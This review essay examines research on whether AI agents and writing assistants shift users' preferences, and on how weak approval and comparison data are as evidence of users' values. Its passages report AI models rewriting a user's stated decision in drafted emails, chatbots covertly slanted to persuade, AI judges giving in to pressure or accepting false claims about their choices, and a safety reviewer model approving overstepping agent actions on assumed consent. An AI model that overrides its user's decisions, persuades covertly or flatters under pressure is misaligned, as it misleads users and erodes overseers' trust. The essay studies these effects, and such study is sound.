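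Metzger and colleagues estimated how often people remembered whether a statement came from an AI or a person. They based the estimate on mistakes about the exact source, because someone who forgets that a statement came from ChatGPT but remembers that it came from an AI should guess another chatbot rather than an encyclopedia. The estimate was zero for statements from AI websites and 12% for statements from human websites.

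However, participants in Metzger and colleagues' experiment rarely remembered the specific website either, so they were probably ignoring sources altogether. The experiment also didn't test whether people confuse an AI's contributions with their own. It does suggest that a user who sees "your agent picked this hotel" in passing may not remember it. But participants were never told which websites used AI, so a clearer label might work better.

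### Low ownership and fading memory

These results are compatible if people can feel that something isn't theirs and later forget where it came from. The user who approves the quiet hotel may feel no ownership of the choice that evening, but a month later may remember the hotel and forget that the agent found it.

Nobody has followed this process from start to finish. Chi and colleagues asked participants only on the first day who had written their goals, and Zindulka and colleagues never asked whether an idea felt like the participant's own. If people's sense of ownership automatically rose as they forgot the source, Chi and colleagues should have seen some sign of it after two weeks, unless their participants still remembered the source perfectly.

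They probably did remember, because retyping three goals that an AI has written about your life is unusual, and they did it only once. Zindulka and colleagues' participants had to keep track of 40 ideas, some their own and some the chatbot's, with sentences from either source. Someone who approves an agent's small purchases and bookings every day, and makes others alone, is more like those participants, and is more likely to lose track than someone who lets an agent book one expensive holiday.

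For a rough estimate of how much this could matter, suppose an agent randomly picks a quiet hotel for people who don't know whether they prefer quiet hotels or central ones, and 62% of them later believe they picked it themselves. Using the figures from the earlier worked example, those people would be 80% confident that they prefer quiet hotels, and the rest would be 50% confident. The average would be about 69% instead of 50%. The 62% comes from brainstorming, so the figure for hotels could be very different.

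Even people who remember the source may be influenced, as the students in Olson and colleagues' study were. Zindulka and colleagues also cite evidence that AI systems can shift their users' opinions.

### The missing experiment

As of December 2026, no study on the preprint server arXiv seems to have measured users' preferences before and after an agent made a choice for them and asked them to approve it. A psychology or marketing journal may have published one. Several studies come close but leave out an essential part.

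In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people said whether they wanted support from an AI or a human, but didn't always get what they asked for. They rated the AI above humans only if they had wanted the AI and got it. But talking to an AI affected their later choices whatever they had wanted at first. In a longer study with five-minute conversations over 28 days, the share of people who preferred an AI for personal conversations rose from 25.4% to 31.9%. So people can come to want something they didn't choose, though they may have learned from trying it that they liked it.

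*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeated the card trick with pairs of texts and 50 people, but no agent chose anything for them. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) used an AI agent to predict the lottery choices of 296 people. It scored the predictions against the people's own choices, so it wouldn't show whether an agent can change what people choose.

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) comes closest to testing this directly. In the experiment, 360 Americans each played an investor with $10,000 in a startup. Working with a scripted AI assistant, they wrote and sent a letter encouraging others to invest. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor pulled out most of their own money. Every participant chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a letter cancelling the investment.

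For 60 people, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and didn't mention the change. They could send the letter, ask for changes or hold it back. Forty-five (75%) sent it as a suspension, seven asked for a correction and then sent a letter that cancelled the investment, and eight sent nothing. As a group, the 60 reported no more effort by the assistant to change their minds than people whose assistant had obeyed.

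Yang then asked participants what they finally intended. In the group with the altered letter, 70.0% said they wanted to suspend the investment, compared with 43.3% of those whose assistant had written the cancellation they asked for. This looks like adoption, because users approved a letter in which the AI had replaced their decision and were then more likely to say they wanted what it had written.

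The 43.3% figure is a reason for caution. Many of these people changed their minds even though they had received exactly the letter they requested, so their decision to cancel can't have been firm. The story had led everyone to that decision. The result would be more impressive if the assistant had shifted a preference that people held before the study.

Open disagreement also had an effect. When the assistant questioned the decision without mentioning the participant's earlier reasons, 56.7% ended up wanting to suspend. The figure was higher with the altered letter, but the difference was not reliable. People who read the altered letter may simply have been persuaded that suspending was a good idea.

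It isn't clear that approving the letter made the difference either. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said they wanted to suspend, and by subtraction, so did 8 of the 15 who didn't send it. The second group is far too small for a useful comparison, and people who already liked the idea of suspending would have been more willing to send the letter. The other 11 senders said they still wanted to cancel, so they had approved something that didn't match their stated wishes, like users who regret a message that an AI drafted.

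The assistant in this experiment followed a script, but real models make similar changes. Yang had six AI models help an imaginary founder think through taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. In 36 of 90 replies, the model wrote an email announcing a pause, a delay or a plan to go public later. Only nine emails conveyed the decision as the founder had made it.

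Yang asked about people's intentions right after they dealt with the letter, and can't tell whether they noticed the change. A second survey a week later could have asked what they now wanted to do with the investment and which letter they had originally requested. Someone who wanted to suspend the investment and wrongly remembered asking for that would have adopted the assistant's choice in both preference and memory.

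## Do stated views move toward what an AI selects or writes?

People in Yang's experiment moved toward the letter their assistant had altered. In other experiments, with writing assistants, recommender systems and chatbots, people's stated views also often move toward what the AI produced, mostly by modest amounts. The content may persuade them. When the AI gives a number, they may anchor on it, starting their own estimate from that number and ending up too close to it. Or they may infer what they think from having accepted the text. Only this last explanation depends on people having approved the text, and it has the least direct evidence.

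### Writing with a one-sided assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. Two of the three groups had a writing assistant built on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Whenever a writer paused, the assistant suggested a continuation, which the writer could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the suggestions praise social media in one group and criticize it in the other.

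In a survey soon after they finished writing, 45% of the people with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations. The critical assistant moved people 0.19 standard deviations the other way. Few people noticed the slant. Even among those who probably disagreed with the assistant, only 30% said its suggestions were unbalanced.

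The posts shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice as much as the opinions. So people wrote things supporting the assistant's side that they didn't fully come to believe, and the text someone accepts can overstate how far their views have moved.

Jakesch and colleagues also asked participants at the end what they had thought of social media before the discussion. The assistants were assigned at random, so the groups' earlier views should have been about the same. Yet the assistant affected these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people may have moved toward the assistant's view and come to believe they had held it all along, though a difference this small could be partly chance.

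Several of the same researchers, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, later ran two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes the first, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote alone, some had suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing without help. On a five-point scale, people who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

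Reading the arguments therefore seems to shift people's views less than writing with them. But people read the list once, before they started writing, whereas the suggestions appeared just when they were looking for something to say. An argument may persuade better at that moment than in a list, even if the writer accepts none of the suggested text.

About 30% of the people with the assistant accepted none of its suggestions, and Dolan reports that their attitudes shifted too. But Williams-Ceci told Dolan that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could describe an average over everyone. If they did shift as a group, the explanation can't only be that people infer their views from the suggestions they accept. The shift would also be more impressive because, in the 2023 experiment, the people who turned down suggestions were mostly those who disagreed with the assistant.

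In the second experiment, the researchers measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of people who had a slanted assistant, this time based on GPT-4, shifted toward its side, while the opinions of people without one didn't change. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three quarters of the people who received AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

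The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says "nothing helped" in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

The failure of the warnings is some evidence against self-perception theory. On that theory, people who learn that a machine slanted their essay should treat the essay as weaker evidence of what they think. But an argument from a biased source can still be good, and someone who has thought of three reasons to keep standardized tests doesn't forget them after learning about the bias.

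Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments weren't designed to identify the mechanism. She thinks it could be self-perception, dissonance or "biased scanning", in which writing for one side makes that side's reasons come to mind more easily. *Reactive Writers* (2026) notes that researchers know little about how this influence unfolds as an assistant introduces new ideas. They also don't know how long it lasts, because the later experiments, like the one from 2023, measured only short-term effects.

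### A rating with no argument

Recommender systems predict how much a user will like something, and many show the prediction as a rating. A rating contains no reasons, so it is a cleaner test of anchoring than an essay.

*Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013) reports three laboratory experiments. In the first, about 200 people watched the same episode of a television comedy and rated it out of five stars. Some were told that a recommender system had predicted 4.5 stars, and others that it had predicted 1.5. The researchers had made up both numbers. People who saw the high number before the episode gave it 3.48 stars on average, and those who saw the low one gave it 2.78, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations.

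The gap was similar (3.43 against 2.88) when people saw the number only after the episode, just before they rated it. So the number can change people's ratings without changing how they experience a comedy, by affecting how they turn a vague liking into stars.

In the second experiment, with 197 people, a real recommender system predicted each person's ratings from their earlier ones, and the researchers raised or lowered some predictions by 1.5 stars. People rated items about half a star higher after a raised prediction than after a lowered one, which is about a sixth of the three-star gap between the two kinds of prediction. Showing unaltered predictions made no difference compared with showing none. In the third experiment, 61 people rated jokes, and the effect on their ratings grew in proportion to the change in the predictions.

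Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how reliable the system seems, and so isn't purely numerical. When they described the system as still being in a test phase, the gap between the high and low groups fell from 0.70 stars to 0.25 and was no longer significant. Their conclusion is plausible, but each group had only about 30 people, and the drop of 0.45 stars has a standard error of roughly 0.35, so it could easily be chance. The evidence that users' ratings move toward the system's is much stronger, and more recent work such as *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) treats this as a known problem with users' ratings.

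An agent that describes a hotel as a 95% match could therefore raise the rating a user gives after the stay without making them like the hotel more. If a developer then trained the agent on that rating, the agent would partly be learning from its own prediction. Adomavicius and colleagues collected ratings straight after the episode, so their results don't show whether anyone would have given the same rating a week later, without a predicted rating in view, or chosen to watch another episode.

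### Hearing from an AI what one values

An agent can also describe its user, for example by saying "You care more about quiet than about location." Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether such descriptions affect moral judgements. Participants decided whether a donated kidney should go to a patient who would live longer with it or to one who had more children to support. Most participants also read what they took to be an AI's assessment of their values. In fact, the computer had randomly picked whether to tell them that they cared about life expectancy or about dependents.

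In the first study, 91 people made ten choices, read an assessment supposedly based on them, and made the same ten choices again. The assessment had no detectable effect. In the second study, 322 people began by answering general questions instead, and all but a control group then read an assessment before making any choices. Those whose assessment stressed life expectancy chose the patient expected to live longer 56% of the time, compared with 45% in the control group. The difference was not quite significant, even on a one-tailed test (p = 0.056). Assessments that stressed dependents had no reliable effect.

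A third study, with 369 people, found a smaller difference for life expectancy (45% against 40%, p = 0.15). When the same assessment was attributed to "expert psychologists", the figure rose to 60%, clearly different from both. So random feedback may have influenced people somewhat when they thought it came from an AI, but only in one direction, only on choices made immediately afterwards, and less than when they thought it came from human experts.

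The second study also shows that people's agreement with an assessment can be a misleading measure of its influence. Chan and colleagues asked some participants whether they agreed with their assessment before they chose. Among those who agreed, people with the life-expectancy assessment chose the longer-lived patient 69% of the time, compared with 34% for people with the dependents assessment. But people presumably agreed with assessments that already fitted them, so this gap probably overstates the assessments' influence. The 21 who denied caring more about dependents went on to choose the longer-lived patient 81% of the time. An agent that recorded only the descriptions its users accepted would greatly overestimate its influence or its insight.

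The AI's assessments contained no reasons or numbers, so if their effect is real, arguments and anchoring can't explain it. People would have had to trust the AI to know something about them. The assessment had no effect in the first study, perhaps because people had already made ten similar choices and settled on a rule, as Chan and colleagues suggest.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people saw the AI's output while working on the same question the researchers later asked them about. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot mostly for other things. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

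For the next eight weeks, 1,422 of these people had a version with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. It was told to do this in one or two sentences, at most once per conversation, and only when the subject came up naturally. The others had the ordinary version, and 632 of them were due to have one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

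Eight weeks of covert argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero, and moved support for the government paying every adult $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations and support by 21 points.

The effect is small partly because the chatbot seldom had an opening to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never saw it mentioned. But adjusting for people who never received the intended argument only doubles the effect, to 0.068. People whose interests gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those whose interests gave it few, but were no more persuaded. Passing remarks seem to persuade people only weakly, even when they are frequent.

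The comparison isn't quite even, because Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation as soon as it ended, while many of the covert remarks were weeks old by the final survey. Velez and colleagues had planned a follow-up four weeks later but dropped it. Among people who'd had an opening for a covert remark in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect was 0.14 standard deviations after the same adjustment, about two fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This group wasn't random, so the figure is only suggestive, but the effect of the covert remarks may have faded over time, which would explain part of the tenfold gap.

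The researchers did measure persistence in an earlier test with the same participants. They paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented social media favourably to half of them and gave the other half a balanced view. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, of which 0.101 remained three weeks later.

The open conversation about basic income moved people's views by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, almost exactly as much as Williams-Ceci and colleagues' writing assistant did. Participants saw far more intent to persuade in the open conversation than in a neutral chat, but their views still shifted. Although the writing assistant's purpose was hidden, people spent several minutes on the issue in both cases. Spending that time seems to matter more than whether people can tell that the AI is trying to persuade them.

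An AI travel agent wouldn't have to wait for a chance to bring up travel, since every booking is about it. These results suggest that adding a line such as "quiet area, good for sleeping" beneath each hotel will do little by itself to change the user's stated views. A ten-minute discussion with the agent about where to stay could change them a good deal more.

### Telling the causes apart

None of these experiments was designed to separate content, anchoring and inference from acceptance, but each of these three explanations predicts different results when the set-up changes. The table shows what the simplest version of each predicts.

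| Change to the experiment | If the content persuades | If a number anchors | If people infer from accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the arguments with nothing to accept | Views still shift | No shift | No shift |
| Show a score with no reasons | No shift | Views shift | No shift |
| Ask again later, with the output out of sight | The shift lasts while people remember the arguments | The shift mostly disappears | The shift lasts while people remember accepting |
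| Remind people what they thought before | Little difference | Little difference | A smaller shift |
| Make the same text easier to accept for a random half | Little difference | Little difference | A larger shift |

The best evidence for any of the three comes from Adomavicius and colleagues, who showed people a score with no reasons. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' list of arguments gave people nothing to accept and moved their views less than the suggestions did, a difference that could reflect acceptance or timing. In a similar comparison from Yang's experiment, the altered letter had no reliable advantage over an assistant that openly questioned the decision.

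The most direct test of inference would be to vary how easy the text is to accept, but none of these researchers tried it. It would avoid comparing people who accept the text with people who refuse it, who differ to begin with. However, it would need a very large sample. If accepting a text moved someone's view by 0.2 standard deviations, and an easier button led an extra 30% of people to accept, the average difference between the groups would be only 0.06 standard deviations. Researchers would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. They would need far fewer if they made one group insert the text, but people who have no choice about accepting something have little reason to infer anything from it.

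Biased scanning doesn't fit neatly into any column, because a writer who accepts the start of a sentence in favour of standardized tests and finishes it from memory has supplied some of the persuasive content themselves. To detect biased scanning, researchers could ask people afterwards to list every reason they can think of on both sides, and check whether the lists are more one-sided among people who wrote with the assistant than among people who read its arguments.

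### Belief offloading

In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) describe a longer process that could begin with shifts like these. In belief offloading, a person hands an AI system the work of forming or maintaining a belief, deliberately or not. Guingrich and colleagues count it as offloading only if the person adopts the belief at least partly because of the AI's output, reasons or acts on it, and keeps doing so over time and in other situations.

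Guingrich and colleagues give the example of a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot which supermarket to use. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and gradually comes to seem posh, to others and to themselves, although their own values would have led them to ALDI, a discount chain. If the chatbot had compared the nearby shops on price and quality and the newcomer had picked ALDI, they would have handed over only the search, which Guingrich and colleagues call ordinary cognitive offloading.

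Guingrich and colleagues rightly include people who feel they decided for themselves, and ask whether the belief lasts. By that standard, none of the experiments above demonstrates belief offloading. The writing experiments show that views depended on the AI's output, but only in the short term. The social media test followed people for three weeks but recorded only what they said. Guingrich and colleagues offer a conceptual framework and no new data, so the process as a whole remains a hypothesis.

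The definition also counts some persuasion as offloading. Guingrich and colleagues give the example of someone who endorses a claim mainly because an AI endorsed it, which is deference. But their first condition is also met when the AI's framing or summary of the evidence plays a real part in what the person concludes. Someone who read a good argument from a chatbot, checked it, accepted it and acted on it for years would meet all three conditions. That person has learned something and could defend the belief better than most people, so it would be odd to say they had offloaded it.

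Guingrich and colleagues also expect a change in one belief to spread to related beliefs, especially if the first belief is central. The little evidence here suggests otherwise. In Olson and colleagues' experiment, the change didn't spread even to other items on the same questionnaire, though the altered answers may not have been central to how participants saw themselves.

The newcomer may have acquired only a habit, not a belief. People go back to a supermarket because it's on the way home and they know where the bread is. A researcher could test this by having a chatbot randomly recommend Waitrose to some newcomers and ALDI to others, then asking them months later which shop suits them and why. If the Waitrose group still shopped there but said ALDI would suit them better, they would have acquired only a habit from the recommendation. If they were more likely than the ALDI group to say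 they had always cared about good produce, some of them would have adopted the chatbot's choice as their own.

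## What does an approval reveal about a user's values?

A researcher can ask the newcomer months later which shop suits them, but an agent's developer often has only a log of the hotels and purchases a user approved. Developers can collect these logs easily, and can easily read too much into them.

### Comparisons and approvals

When people compare two outputs for preference-based training, developers mostly interpret their picks with a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a score, $r$, and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often people pick one over the other:

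$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any gap into a probability. Options with equal scores each win half the time. An option that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. Nobody can observe the scores directly, so the reward model has to learn them from the picks. For each comparison, its training reduces this loss:

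$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is large when the model has given the rejected option a much higher score.

Comparisons between hotels depend only on the gaps between their scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing. Comparisons therefore don't show whether someone likes either option. A person who prefers a damp room to one above a nightclub may not want a damp room. An approval seems to provide this information, because it suggests that the option was good enough, but it doesn't specify the alternative.

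We could treat an approval as a comparison between the hotel and the trouble of refusing it:

$$P(\text{approve}) = \sigma(r_{\text{hotel}} - r_{\text{refuse}})$$

The log doesn't contain $r_{\text{refuse}}$, which changes with the user's circumstances. If the hotel scores 1 and refusing scores 0, the user approves 73% of the time. Late at night, when the user dreads searching further, refusing might score −2, and the same user would approve the same hotel 95% of the time. A developer who sees approvals rise from 73% to 95% can't tell whether the agent is finding better hotels or the user is more tired.

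### When users don't look

Even this assumes that the user considers the hotel at all. A simple model shows what happens when they often don't. It is only an illustration and doesn't come from data. Suppose the user really checks a proposal with probability $a$, and finds a checked proposal acceptable with probability $q$. They approve everything they don't check. Then

$$P(\text{approve}) = (1-a) + a \cdot q$$

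A user who checks one proposal in five ($a = 0.2$), accepts half of those ($q = 0.5$) and approves the rest unchecked has an approval rate of 0.1 + 0.8, or 90%. A user who checks everything and likes 90% of it has the same approval rate, and so does one who checks a tenth of the proposals, refuses all of those and approves the rest unchecked.

Before the first user responds, any given proposal has a 50% chance of being acceptable to them. An approval raises that chance to 0.5 out of 0.9, or about 56%, so the developer learns very little from it. A refusal is much more informative, because in this model users refuse only what they have checked and disliked, but the developer sees one refusal for every nine approvals.

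Inattention also makes it harder to see which kind of hotel a user prefers. Suppose a user who checked every proposal would accept 90% of quiet hotels and 50% of central ones, a difference of 40 points. If they checked only a fifth of the proposals and approved the rest unread, the rates would be 98% and 90%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would then need about 134 proposals of each kind instead of 17.

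With enough data, approval rates would still rank the two kinds of hotel correctly if the user checks both equally often. Otherwise, the ranking can be reversed. Suppose the user approves every hotel they don't check. They check 80% of central hotels, because these cost more, and accept 80% of those they check, so they approve 84% of central hotels. If they check only 20% of quiet hotels and accept half of those, they approve 90%. An agent trained on these approvals would favour quiet hotels, although the user likes central ones better.

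### How often people approve

The best data on real approvals come from coding agents, which often ask permission before they run a command or change a file. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of these requests, up from 93% in the company's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The agent may have become better at proposing acceptable actions, or its users may have become less attentive, and the approval rate doesn't show which.

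Anthropic also reports an experiment that gives a rough idea of how often people check what they approve. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they refused only about 5%.

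If nobody who checked would have accepted such a command, these percentages estimate $a$. The table combines them with the 97% approval rate to show what share of ordinary actions users would accept if they checked.

| Share of requests the user checks | Share of actions they would accept on checking |
|---|---|
| 100% | 97% |
| 17% | 82% |
| 13.6% | 78% |
| 5% | 40% |

The last row is hard to believe because, as Anthropic points out, most requests are probably for safe, routine commands. But the approval rate alone doesn't rule it out. The estimates of $a$ are also shaky. Some testers may have read the command without recognizing the danger, and they were in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage their own projects. Anthropic was also making a case for replacing these requests with automatic checks.

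The same company's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. A plan gives people more to disagree with than a single command does, and they may reject one simply because it needs another draft. Still, a developer would probably learn more about what users care about from their responses to plans than from a far larger number of permission clicks.

Many developers who carefully review the code an agent writes still approve some of its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as reading sensitive files or running destructive commands, and found that 64% often approved at least one type without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, the figure was 61%, not reliably lower than the 67% among the rest.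 Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve without close review than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjustment for how often and how long they had used agents.

In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Most (76.6%) looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Such uneven attention can reverse a ranking, because people will refuse the actions they examine closely more often than equally unwelcome actions they barely check.

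The study recommends not treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, and letting users say whether they are refusing a single action or a whole approach. Someone who refuses a hotel because of its cancellation policy hasn't rejected its neighbourhood, so an agent can learn the wrong thing even from an informative refusal.

People can also stop approving each action individually. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5% for new users. Their interruptions provide much of the information that refusals used to, but these users may never have seen an action that went ahead.

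Since August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in a mode where another AI model reviews the agent's actions. That model can infer too much from an approval. In tests on 52 real cases where the agent had overstepped, it allowed 17% of the actions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the model had recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, for example because they had allowed something similar before.

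Someone booking a hotel probably checks a request more carefully than a programmer at the fiftieth prompt of the day, because they see fewer requests and are spending their own money. These figures are therefore a poor guide to the value of $a$ for travel, but they show that people can have a very high approval rate while checking very little.

### Swapped answers and reversed labels

Developers who want better evidence can pay people to compare outputs carefully. *Aligning to Illusions* adapts the card trick to these comparisons and argues that they are unreliable too. It reports three experiments, with human judges, AI judges and reward models.

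In the first study, 50 people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies from HH-RLHF, a public collection of human comparisons that Anthropic had used to train an assistant. After some choices, participants explained their decision on a new page that showed the chosen reply. In four rounds per person, the page instead showed the rejected reply, labeled as the one they had chosen. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%). AI models then sorted the written reasons by what they described, with some manual checking.

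| What the reasons described | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The swap itself | 9.0% |
| The reply the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The rejected reply, now on the screen | 21.0% |
| Nothing specific to either reply | 35.5% |

Reasons that were specific enough to trace described the real choice more often than the swapped one. Many participants must still have had the reply they chose in mind, perhaps because they wrote from memory and barely read the page. Only about a fifth of the swaps led to anything like adoption. Nobody had to choose again, so the experiment doesn't show that preferences changed even in those cases.

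The paper treats unreported swaps as faulty training data. But participants had already made their choices when the swap came, and an ordinary labelling system would have recorded those choices correctly. The 91% therefore shows how often people would miss a later mistake, such as a software fault that mixed up their answers, not how often labels are wrong. The paper mentions one such fault, a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset. Correcting it changed the preferred reply in nearly half of all examples.

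Participants in the experiment agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56.1% of the time. If one reply in every pair were better, and participants and the original labelers were equally good at spotting it and made their mistakes independently, each group would have been right about 67% of the time. More likely, many pairs had no clear winner or people wanted different things from a chatbot. In either case, a single comparison is weak evidence of what people in general value.

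AI judges sometimes accept a choice they didn't make as their own. In the second experiment, fifteen models picked one of two replies and explained why. The experimenter then spoke as if each model had picked the other reply and asked for more detail. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33.0% of the time. The models could reread their explanations, so this barely tested their memory. When they had given a choice without an explanation, four of them accepted the false claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate, for example, rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

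Open pressure worked far better. The experimenter correctly stated the model's choice, said the other reply was much better and suggested that the model reconsider. Across the thirteen models that received this version correctly, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. The paper also reports that models yielded more easily when their preference was weak, but it counted a preference as weak whenever it disagreed with the human label, even though a model can disagree strongly with a human.

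A developer can avoid both problems by recording an AI judge's first verdict and not arguing with it. But the verdict would still show only how the model ranks two hotels. A more consistent judge won't help the developer learn what a particular user values unless it has good evidence about that user.

In the third experiment, the experimenter trained reward models on 160,800 comparisons after deliberately reversing some of the labels. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved a small model's reward margin, the average gap between its scores for the preferred and rejected replies in a separate test set. Halving a larger model's margin took about 33%. Accuracy, the share of test pairs that the model ranked as people had, fell only slightly. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%.

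If 80% of people prefer one reply and a fifth of the labels are then reversed at random, that reply wins 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the score gap that fits the data shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but the same reply still scores higher. The smaller gap is therefore not a serious problem for a developer who needs only the ranking.

The reversed labels did some practical damage, though. When the experimenter used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, the picks improved less as the share of reversed labels rose, and not at all at 50%, where the labels were no better than coin tosses. (The experimenter measured improvement with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the comparison favoured that model's own picks.) The score each model gave its own pick still rose as the number of replies grew. This was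 almost inevitable, since adding replies can't lower the highest score, but a developer who watched only that score would have missed the problem.

The model trained on coin tosses tended to give longer replies higher scores, with a rank correlation of 0.39 between length and score. Similarly, an agent trained on uninformative approvals could consistently favor certain hotels without having learned that preference from any of its users.

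It also mattered which labels the experimenter reversed. Reversing the labels on a random 30% of training pairs changed the small model's ranking of about 20% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the clearest winners changed 23%, but reversing the 30% that were closest changed 40%. This is worrying because people probably make most of their mistakes on close calls.

However, the experimenter chose all these rates. Nobody has shown that choice blindness reverses 16% of real labels, or any other share, and we can't infer the share from the 91% in the first experiment. Reversed labels also differ from unchecked approvals, because random reversals pull every result towards 50%, while unchecked approvals pull it towards 100%. The ranking can stay the same under either kind of error if the errors fall evenly, but not if users examine central hotels and approve quiet ones without checking.

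### The wording of the question

Even an attentive person's answer depends on what they think the question is. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people how a simple delivery game was scored. A vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then watched pairs of short routes and chose between them.

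People can sensibly compare routes in at least two ways. They can add up the points within each clip, or they can judge how far the driver departed from the best possible play. These methods sometimes favour different routes, because a route can collect more points in the clip while showing worse decisions. Researchers who assume the wrong method when building a reward model will misinterpret people's answers.

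The researchers tried to steer people towards one method or the other. Displaying the relevant totals next to the routes worked for both methods, and so did training people to calculate them. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking people which route had "better immediate outcomes", rather than which they preferred, reliably moved them towards counting points. Asking which route reflected "better decision-making" produced no reliable shift. In a version of the game with an element of chance, one reworded question shifted answers significantly towards a method the researchers had not intended.

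Everyone had learned the same scoring, so their goals presumably stayed the same while their answers changed. The evidence is strongest for displaying the totals, with about 40 people in each group. The other groups had only nine or ten people. Each person made dozens of judgements, and the significance tests compared these individually, so the results from the smaller groups are less certain than they look.

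Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues regard this influence as useful because developers who know which method their software assumes can design the interface so that people use that method. In most of the tests, this led to better reward models. The same sensitivity is a problem when an agent asks for approval without making clear what a yes means. A user might approve a dull hotel because the agent did well to find any room during a festival. If the system assumes that approval means the user likes the hotel, it will learn that the user enjoys dull hotels. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the similar example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying the ticket was still a poor decision.

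### Choices against instructions

Users can also tell an agent what they want. *Aligning to Illusions* gives reasons to distrust what people say about their choices, and *Should I State or Should I Show?* compares instructions with choices as ways to teach an agent. Its analysis covers 267 people who chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. They later made 13 similar choices themselves. Real money depended on the results.

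An agent that saw only a person's earlier choices correctly predicted 74% of the later ones, and an agent that saw only the instructions predicted 71%. With no information about the person, the same AI model got 65% right, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions added six. Revealed preferences therefore had a small advantage over instructions.

Two difficult choices were enough to match the instructions. With two easy choices, where one lottery was plainly better, the agent predicted only 68%. Many approvals are probably like the easy choices. If a user would have taken almost any clean hotel under the price limit, accepting this one reveals little about how they differ from other travellers.

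The instructions fell short mainly because people found them hard to write. When the researchers had an AI model, Claude, describe each person's preferences from their 13 choices, an agent that saw only the description predicted 73% of the later choices. So a written description can be almost as informative as the choices. People also had little idea which method suited them. Choices worked better for 46% of participants, instructions worked better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When one agent was better, only 56% of participants handed their decisions to it, which isn't reliably better than guessing.

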